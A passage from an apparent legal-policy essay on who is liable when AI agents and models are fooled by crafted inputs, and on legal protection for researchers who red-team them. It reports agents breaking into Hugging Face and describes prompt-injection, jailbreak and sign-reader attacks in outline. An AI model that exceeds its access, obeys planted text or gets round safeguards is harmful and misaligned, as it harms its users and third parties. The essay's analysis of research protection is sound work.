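The FTC's best-known case about a crafted input, *In the Matter of Guess?, Inc* (2003), concerned SQL injection. According to the FTC, the clothing company's website had been open to this attack since at least October 2000, and in February 2002 a visitor used it to read customers' credit card numbers. Guess had told customers that it always kept this information in an unreadable, encrypted form. Experts had warned about such attacks since 1997, and in 1998 a security organisation offered free measures to prevent them.

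Guess settled without admitting it had broken the law. The FTC announced that the company would have to set up a comprehensive security programme and have an independent professional certify it within a year, then every other year.

Khanna cites the FTC's case against Guess as evidence that developers have a duty to defend against SQL injection, and argues that developers of agents may owe their users a similar duty over indirect prompt injection. But the case is a limited precedent because no court ruled on it. The FTC also specifically alleged that Guess had misled customers about its security, so a company that had made no promises about security would have had a better defence.

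A more recent complaint doesn't depend entirely on promises. In December 2025 the FTC announced an action against Illusory Systems, which traded as Nomad and ran a service for moving cryptocurrency between networks. *In the Matter of Illusory Systems, Inc* alleges that new code made the service accept messages it should have rejected. In August 2022 attackers took about $186 million within hours, and users lost more than $100 million even after some of the money was recovered.

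The FTC accused Nomad of unfair security practices as well as false claims. Nomad had mostly tested whether its software accepted valid messages, and hadn't tested how it would respond to certain invalid messages that the FTC considered reasonably foreseeable. It also had no "circuit breaker" to stop the service when suspicious transactions began. Nomad's software was not AI, but both criticisms could apply to an agent that can make payments.

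### What is reasonable when no complete fix exists?

In a statement on its first 50 data security settlements, the FTC (2014) said that it requires reasonable, not perfect, security and that a breach doesn't by itself show that a company broke the law. What is reasonable depends on the amount and sensitivity of the consumer information a company holds, the company's size and complexity, and the cost of available security tools.

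Guess clearly failed this test because the remedy was well known and free. In a later complaint about SQL injection, reproduced by the SANS Internet Storm Center, the FTC also stressed that the defences were simple, cheap and readily available. No equivalent remedy is available for prompt injection, so the FTC couldn't reasonably demand that an agent resist every attack.

It could still require measures that limit the harm. The NCSC recommends ordinary software safeguards that restrict an agent's actions whatever the model generates. It also endorses the rule that when a model processes text from somebody, the agent's privileges should drop to that person's level. Under that rule, Maya's agent would have had no more access to her bank account while reading the turnip page than the page's author had. The NCSC also advises companies to log failed attempts to use an agent's tools, because an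 attacker will probably need several tries.

These measures resemble the circuit breaker that Nomad lacked. They exist, they don't depend on solving prompt injection, and an outsider can check whether a company uses them. A company that let an agent send $5,000 to a stranger without any check would struggle to argue that it could have done nothing more.

Specific measures would also make an FTC order easier to defend in court. *When Congress Makes No Policy Choice*, an article in the Columbia Law Review, describes the agency's 2018 loss to LabMD, a medical testing company, in a federal appeals court. The court objected that the FTC hadn't specified which security measures LabMD had failed to take and would have to adopt. The FTC would avoid that objection if it ordered a company to ask the customer before paying a new recipient, rather than to "resist prompt injection."

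The FTC may not be eager to try. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) describes the agency's approach to AI as focused on false claims about what products can do, in line with the government's aim of limiting legal theories that might impede innovation. A company that advertises its agent as immune to prompt injection therefore seems to run a greater risk than one that sells an equally weak agent without making that claim. This approach protects customers from lies but gives companies little reason to improve their products if they can keep quiet instead.

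### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

*Article 15* of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, the technical solutions must include measures to prevent, detect and respond to "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". The article treats these inputs as a cybersecurity matter even if nobody has broken into the system.

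The EU AI Act also deals separately with ordinary errors. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that a model's output can change unexpectedly for adversarial or non-adversarial reasons. Mud on a sign would fall under the Act's paragraph on errors and faults, and a sticker designed to fool the sign reader under its paragraph on attacks. A maker has to consider both, so the difficulty of telling them apart matters less than it does in criminal law.

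Article 15 requires measures "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks", not complete protection, so a company can make the same arguments about cost and feasibility as it can under the FTC's reasonableness test. The article also does not explicitly address jailbreaks, and a company could argue that its own customer is not an unauthorised third party.

The bigger limit is that Article 15 covers only high-risk systems. The list of these includes software that screens job applications, so its maker would have to consider hidden text in résumés. It also includes systems that identify people remotely, such as a street camera that picks people out of a crowd. It excludes systems that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be, such as a face check at a locked gate, though fooling the gate may do more harm. Maya's agent and the furniture shop's chatbot are probably not high-risk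 either.

None of this applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, set new dates:

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Article 15, for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment | December 2, 2027 |
| Article 15, for AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2028 |
| Safeguards against generating intimate images without consent, or child sexual abuse material | December 2, 2026 |
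| Duties on general-purpose models | Already in force |

A system already on the market before its compliance date generally does not have to meet Article 15 until its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design does not change.

### Jailbreaks and the most capable models

The new rule on sexual images addresses jailbreaks more directly than Article 15 does. A provider may not sell a system that lacks reasonable safeguards if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result. According to a recital, providers must account for foreseeable ways around the safeguards that don't require significant technical changes to the system. They must also correct problems that users report. A provider can meet the standard by using state-of-the-art measures that demonstrably make such images sufficiently unlikely, so one successful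 jailbreak wouldn't prove a violation.

The Act places separate duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", which it presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Under Article 55, these developers must carry out adversarial testing, reduce serious risks and ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection". Much of that protection is against theft of the model's parameters, but a recital also mentions the circumvention of safety measures, which is what a jailbreak does. These duties began in August 2025, and the law firm Steptoe confirms that the 2026 amendments did not delay them.

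Article 55 therefore covers the developer of a leading chatbot even if the chatbot is not a high-risk system. It is less useful to Maya because it addresses large-scale risks rather than a single customer's losses.

### Software, cars and compensation

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for software and connected devices, which could include a browser with a built-in agent. Better Regulation's *Article 71 Entry into force and application* (2024) gives December 11, 2027 as the act's main starting date. Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since September 11, 2026.

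The Cyber Resilience Act forbids selling products with known exploitable vulnerabilities. If that phrase covered the general tendency of language models to follow planted instructions, nobody could sell an agent in Europe. Regulators will more likely apply it to particular flaws such as EchoLeak, and address the general tendency through the Act's requirement to reduce the impact of attacks. Under the 2026 amendments, a high-risk AI system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's conditions will count as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act.

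Neither law directly covers the altered stop sign. The Cyber Resilience Act excludes most motor vehicles, and the AI Act leaves them to vehicle safety legislation, though the Commission must consider Article 15 when it writes new vehicle rules. For now, the main rule is UN Regulation 155, which has applied to all new cars in the EU since July 2024. It requires manufacturers to identify and manage cyber risks, and its list of threats includes interference with sensors. But it defines cybersecurity as protection from threats to electrical or electronic components, and a carmaker could argue that a sticker on a sign threatens none of them.

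The United States hasn't adopted that regulation. Its road safety regulator can order a recall if a defect creates an unreasonable risk. This is close to what Calo and colleagues wanted, because the regulator doesn't have to decide whether somebody hacked the car.

Someone injured in a crash may be able to seek compensation under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product and covers products that go on sale after December 9, 2026. They must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and a court must consider relevant cybersecurity requirements when deciding this.

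Under the directive, a manufacturer can't reduce what it owes the victim by pointing out that a third party, such as the person who altered the sign, also contributed to the harm. It can sometimes escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect when the product went on sale, but researchers have published attacks on sign readers since at least 2017. The injured person would still have to persuade a court that people are entitled to expect a car to cope with that particular sign.

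The directive covers death, injury, property damage and the loss of personal data files, but not purely financial loss. If the turnip page made Maya's agent delete her family photographs, she might have a claim for the cost of recovering them, but she wouldn't have one if the page made the agent send away $5,000.

### Who pays for a hijacked agent?

PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) calls the question in its title "wide open". Four parties might bear Maya's $5,000 loss.

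| Party | Reason to make them pay | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The page's author | He planned the theft and took the money | Maya may never find him |
| The model's developer | Its model followed an instruction it should have ignored | No known training stops every injection |
| The operator that sold her the agent | It let the agent make payments without asking her | Its terms of service may limit what it owes |
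| Maya | She connected the agent to her account | She couldn't see the hidden text |

Maya bears the loss if she can't recover the money from anyone else. Her bank might refund an unauthorised payment, but it could reply that she had authorised the agent to make payments for her.

Khanna's proposed duty of care is a negligence standard: companies that deploy agents would pay if they failed to take reasonable precautions. He would also require closer oversight of agents that can act in high-risk industries. The main argument for his proposal is that the operator can reduce the risk, because it chooses the agent's powers and can test the agent, whereas Maya can't inspect every page for invisible text.

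American judges sometimes assess negligence by comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it would be expected to prevent. Suppose an operator with a million customers could ask them to confirm large payments, which would cost $300,000 a year and prevent 200 thefts of $5,000 each, or $1 million in losses. Leaving out that precaution looks careless. It looks reasonable, however, not to redesign the agent if the redesign might prevent the remaining 20 thefts, worth $100,000, but would make the agent so much less useful that the company would lose $10 million in business.

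Developers can object that a negligence standard would make them insurers of a problem nobody knows how to solve. After any successful attack, an expert can probably name a precaution that would have stopped it, and a jury might forget how many other attacks the company had to consider. This risk is real, but it comes from applying the standard badly. A court that applied it properly would not hold the operator in the example liable for the last 20 thefts.

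Those 20 customers would then get nothing from a company that had been careful. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, the lawyer Donald Hawthorne asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care can't eliminate the harm agents do to third parties. The alternative, strict liability, would make the operator pay even if it had been careful. In the example, this would cost the company $100,000 a year, or 10 cents per customer.

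A good case exists for strict liability for small unauthorised payments. US law already caps a credit cardholder's loss from theft at $50, and card companies have stayed in business. Strict liability is harder to justify for large losses, because an injection that works on one copy of an agent may work on all of them. An operator might pay for 20 thefts in most years and 200,000 in a bad one, and an insurer would have trouble pricing that risk.

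American negligence law may not help Maya much in any case, since courts often refuse to award damages for purely financial losses when the parties have no special relationship. She might do better suing the operator under their contract. A pedestrian hit by a car that misread a sign wouldn't have this problem, because the injury is physical.

### Lawsuits so far

No regulator or court appears to have penalised a company specifically because its model was too easy to fool with a crafted input, though several current disputes concern related questions.

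In 2026 a nonprofit sued OpenAI over a July attack in which its own agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports the claim that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were out of control and lacked proper safeguards. Nobody had hijacked those agents with planted text, but a ruling could help establish what an agent's maker owes to third parties. *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic regards liability for autonomous AI as an open question. Congress could settle part of that question. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes a bipartisan push to hold both makers and users of advanced models civilly and criminally liable when people misuse the models.

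*Raine v. OpenAI* comes closer to addressing weak safeguards. The parents of a teenager who died by suicide sued OpenAI in California in August 2025, claiming wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports the allegation that OpenAI blocked requests for copyrighted material but chose not to block conversations about self-harm in the same way.

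OpenAI answered that ChatGPT had directed him to sources of help more than 100 times, and that he repeatedly disguised his intentions to get past its warnings, according to The Decoder. Storyboard18 reports that the company also argued he had broken its terms of use, which prohibit bypassing its safeguards. His family disputes this account and accuses OpenAI of releasing the model despite safety concerns.

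OpenAI's argument would let a developer use a successful jailbreak as a defence. Under American product liability law, manufacturers must often guard against misuse they can foresee, and AI developers know that users disguise their requests, because they test for it. The EU's new rule on sexual images requires providers to prevent foreseeable circumvention. If a court accepted OpenAI's argument in full, a developer with weak safeguards could avoid liability by prohibiting users from getting round them.

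## May researchers test AI systems with crafted inputs?

Terms of use that forbid bypassing a chatbot's safeguards seldom make an exception for people testing whether they work. Researchers can test a model they have downloaded to their own computer, or a product whose owner has given permission. Testing other people's products without permission is riskier. In the United States, tests that only involve typing prompts are probably lawful in most cases, but no statute clearly protects them. Belgium and Portugal have laws that protect security researchers.

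Suppose a graduate student tests whether the furniture shop's chatbot will reveal its secret price list. She types the same message as the customer who wanted a cheap sofa, gets the list and tells the shop. The CFAA has no exception for research, so if the customer's message broke the Act, hers did too. The shop could sue her for breach of contract, or under the Act if it had spent $5,000 investigating. It can also close her account, which may matter more to her if her other work depends on it.

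### Eight attacks under two readings of the law

*Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues, 2020) examines how the CFAA applies to eight kinds of attack. The paper's example is a paying customer of an image recognition service who doesn't know how its model works. The service's terms, based on Google's, ban reverse engineering, disrupting the service and building databases from its answers.

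Federal appeals courts disagreed at the time about what it meant to exceed authorised access. Four of them, covering states such as Illinois and Texas, read the phrase broadly, so that it included using access for an improper purpose, which usually meant breaking an agreement or policy. Three others, covering states such as New York and California, read it narrowly, so that the information had to be off limits to the person for any purpose, and in practice the person had to get past a technical barrier. The table shows whether Siva Kumar and colleagues thought each attack would break the Act.

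| Attack | Access offence, narrow reading | Access offence, broad reading | Damage offence, (a)(5)(A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | No | No | No |
| Working out private features of the training data from the model's answers | No | Possible | No |
| Finding out whether a particular record was in the training data | No | Possible | No |
| Copying the model by querying it | No | Possible | No |
| Reprogramming the model to do a different task | No | Yes | Yes |
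| Poisoning | No | Possible | Yes |
| Tampering with a model before customers download it | Yes | Yes | Possible |
| Exploiting flaws in the surrounding software | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A researcher who copied a model by querying it would therefore have been fairly safe in California but might have committed a crime in Texas.

The last column is less convincing about reprogramming. In the published example, researchers used crafted inputs to make an image classifier count squares. Siva Kumar and colleagues thought this damaged the system's integrity but evasion didn't. Both attacks use only inputs and leave the model's parameters unchanged, so it is hard to see why only one counts as damage. This doubt also matters for people who test chatbots, since a jailbreak also makes a model do something its developer didn't intend.

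Siva Kumar and colleagues predicted that the Supreme Court would choose the narrow reading, and in *Van Buren* it did, which removes much of the risk in the table's broad column. But the Court left open whether a contract can put information off limits. Evasion was safe under the broad reading only because the hypothetical terms of service didn't forbid it. Many chatbots' terms do forbid bypassing safeguards, so a jailbreak could be riskier than it appears in the table if a court let those terms decide what a user may obtain.

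Siva Kumar and colleagues also argued that the narrow reading would improve security. Terms of service may deter researchers from testing a system, but criminals ignore them. A company that can't rely on its terms to prevent attacks has more reason to build technical protection.

### Does legal risk stop people from testing?

The best-known numbers come from conventional security research. In 2016, a group convened by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, surveyed about 400 security researchers. About 60% said the threat of legal action might keep them from working with a company to disclose a flaw. The respondents were volunteers, and the question was about reporting flaws rather than looking for them, so the survey doesn't show how much research the law prevents.

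Evidence about AI is less systematic. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) draws on informal discussions among its 23 authors and their colleagues. Some researchers waited for others to go first, chose milder attacks, or shared their findings only with close contacts. (Red teaming means testing a system by playing the attacker.) The group knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public interest research, but withheld most of the details to protect the researchers. They gave no figures for how common any of this was and acknowledged that their sample left out people who had been too worried to start.

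The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) found no specific case of someone abandoning AI research for fear of section 1201, the copyright provision on bypassing digital locks. It also found many published studies whose researchers had apparently had no trouble. Some did run into account bans, though. One team left Baidu's chatbot Ernie out of its main jailbreak study, partly because repeated attempts led to account suspensions. Midjourney twice banned an artist who was investigating whether its image generator copied other people's work, but he opened new accounts and finished the project.

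NTIA considered the researchers' statements sufficient evidence of a deterrent effect. Researchers don't publish papers on projects they abandon, so the lack of examples is weaker evidence against this effect than it may seem. Still, the known cases suggest that losing an account is a more immediate problem for testers than being sued.

### The Justice Department's policy

In May 2022 the Department of Justice told federal prosecutors for the first time not to charge good-faith security research under the CFAA. To qualify, a researcher must access the computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, try to avoid harming anyone, and use the results mainly to promote security or safety. Legal News (2022) reports that looking for flaws to extort money from a system's owner doesn't qualify. Prosecutors must consult the department's computer crime specialists before bringing any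 CFAA charge. Jones Day's *Department of Justice Significantly Revises Policy on Charging CFAA Violations* (2022) explains that the department will also decline most cases based only on breaking a contract.

The policy would probably protect the student from federal charges, because a leaked price list exposes a fairly ordinary security flaw. The shop could still sue her, because the policy doesn't affect civil liability, as a law firm notes on JD Supra. The policy also doesn't bind state prosecutors, and a later administration could withdraw it.

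It is also unclear what counts as a security flaw in an AI model. If the student tested whether a lender's chatbot gave worse advice to Black customers, she would be looking for discrimination, which the policy doesn't mention. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* quotes Ilona Cohen of HackerOne, which runs bug bounties, as saying that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". HackerOne had asked the department how the policy applied to AI, but was still waiting for further guidance in January 2026.

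### The copyright ruling

Every three years, the Copyright Office recommends temporary exemptions from section 1201. Security research already has an exemption, and in the 2024 round, researchers and the Hacking Policy Council, an industry group, asked for one that would cover testing generative AI for bias and other harmful output.

The U.S. Copyright Office recommended against an exemption, mainly because section 1201 probably didn't cover jailbreak prompts or two other ways around a company's restrictions. A banned researcher who opens a new account still enters a valid password, and a rate limit, which restricts how quickly a user can send messages, only requires her to wait. The Office also worried that an exemption would imply that anyone outside its terms was breaking the law.

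NTIA agreed about accounts and rate limits but thought some prompts might count as circumvention. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's final rule, the Librarian of Congress, who makes the final decision, followed the Office's recommendation and urged Congress to consider the broader issue.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* gives the Hacking Policy Council's view. Researchers can cite the Copyright Office's ruling if a company threatens them under section 1201 over a jailbreak, but someone who breaks encryption to study a model's bias may still be liable. The ruling does not affect the CFAA or contracts.

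The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) says the Office intends to recommend renewing every current exemption except one on medical device repair, so the security research exemption should continue until 2030. The first comments on new proposals in this round are due on December 7, 2026.

### What companies can promise

Most of the student's risk under the CFAA depends on whether she had permission, so the shop could remove much of it by giving her permission in advance. Longpre and colleagues want AI companies to make two commitments of this kind:

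- In a legal safe harbour, the company treats good-faith research as authorised, waives any terms that forbid it and promises not to sue.
- In a technical safe harbour, the company tries not to suspend researchers' accounts, and offers a transparent appeal when it does.

More than 350 people signed an open letter supporting the proposal. Hacking Policy Council and Joint Academic Researchers (2024) told the Copyright Office that this number showed legal uncertainty was likely to deter research. The signatures show that many people were concerned, but not how many had changed their plans.

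Longpre and colleagues found that companies' safe harbours mostly covered traditional security problems, such as unauthorised access to accounts. Meta and Anthropic reserved the right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. OpenAI extended its protection to academic research on model safety after seeing an early draft of Longpre and colleagues' proposal. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) still found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection.

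HackerOne (2026) published a standard safe harbour for AI research in January. Companies that adopt it agree not to take legal action over good-faith tests, to partly relax their terms of service, and to support researchers if others sue them over authorised work. Adoption is voluntary, and the promise covers only systems the company owns or controls. If the furniture shop adopted it, the student could test the shop's chatbot, but the developer of the underlying model could still object that she had broken its rules.

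Bug bounties also give permission, but often on terms written for conventional software. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic's disclosure policy allows researchers to do only what is "minimally required" to prove that a flaw exists. One successful attempt may be enough to prove a software bug, but it may take hundreds of attempts to measure how often an attack works on a model that usually refuses.

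A company's permission can't make illegal content legal. Longpre and colleagues point out that deliberately generating some kinds of images can be a crime even in a test, and recommend that governments provide guidance or protection for such testing.

### Protection in Europe and Britain

Since February 2023, Belgium has protected people who look for vulnerabilities without the owner's consent. They must act without intent to harm, do no more than necessary, report the flaw promptly to the owner and the national cybersecurity centre, and not publish it without the centre's agreement.

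Portugal added a similar protection to its cybercrime law in December 2025. Researchers can't seek any financial gain beyond their normal pay, and they must delete any data they obtained no later than ten days after the flaw is fixed. The law also rules out some methods, including social engineering, and a prosecutor might argue that a tester who persuades a chatbot with a false story is using social engineering. Both countries' laws are about vulnerabilities, so they may not cover a jailbreak that only produces forbidden text.

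Germany's justice ministry proposed an exemption for security researchers in November 2024, but the governing coalition collapsed days later and parliament didn't pass it before the election. Britain's Computer Misuse Act had no defence for security researchers in December 2025, when the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was working on one. A month earlier, the government had proposed a narrower change that would let approved AI developers and child protection groups test whether models can generate child sexual abuse images.

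The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is closer to what Longpre and colleagues want. Developers that sign its safety chapter promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent external evaluators who follow rules against deliberately disrupting the model, misusing private data or endangering the public. Developers normally can't delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days. But the code is voluntary, and this chapter covers only the most capable models, so it wouldn't help someone test an ordinary shop's chatbot.

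### Could attackers claim the same protection?

A broad exemption might protect people who aren't really researchers. Someone could extract instructions for a chemical weapon, keep them, and claim to have been testing the model. Companies opposing the 2024 copyright exemption complained more generally that its supporters had set no clear limits on what counted as research.

Longpre and colleagues reply that protection should depend on what people do rather than who they are. A researcher would have to justify her conduct afterwards, and anything already illegal would stay illegal. This is a good answer for the legal safe harbour, because someone willing to build a chemical weapon is unlikely to be deterred by a lawsuit over terms of service.

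It is less reassuring for the technical one. A company can stop an attack in progress by suspending the account, but at that point it may have no way to tell a researcher from a criminal. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty and suggest that universities or non-profits could approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse. That would help companies identify genuine researchers, but it might exclude people like the artist whom Midjourney banned. The alternative is an independent review after a suspension, which lets the company act first but interrupts honest work.

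They also propose conditions based on those for ordinary security research. Testers should stay within the systems the company has opened to them and avoid disrupting the service or destroying data. If they come across other people's private information, they should stop, report it and delete their copies. They should report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. The student would therefore stop once the chatbot had revealed enough prices to prove the leak, tell the shop, and wait before publishing.

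A developer can usually fix an SQL injection within a 90-day disclosure period, but may still have no complete fix for a jailbreak when the period ends. The same prompt may also work on models from companies the researcher never contacted. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Longpre and others, proposes a standard form for reporting AI flaws and a shared centre to pass reports to every affected developer.

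Researchers can also limit the harmful output they publish. The U.S. Copyright Office noted that researchers studying jailbreaks had shortened harmful answers, printed only a few examples or left the answers out. This makes a paper less useful to an attacker, but it can make the results harder for other researchers to check.
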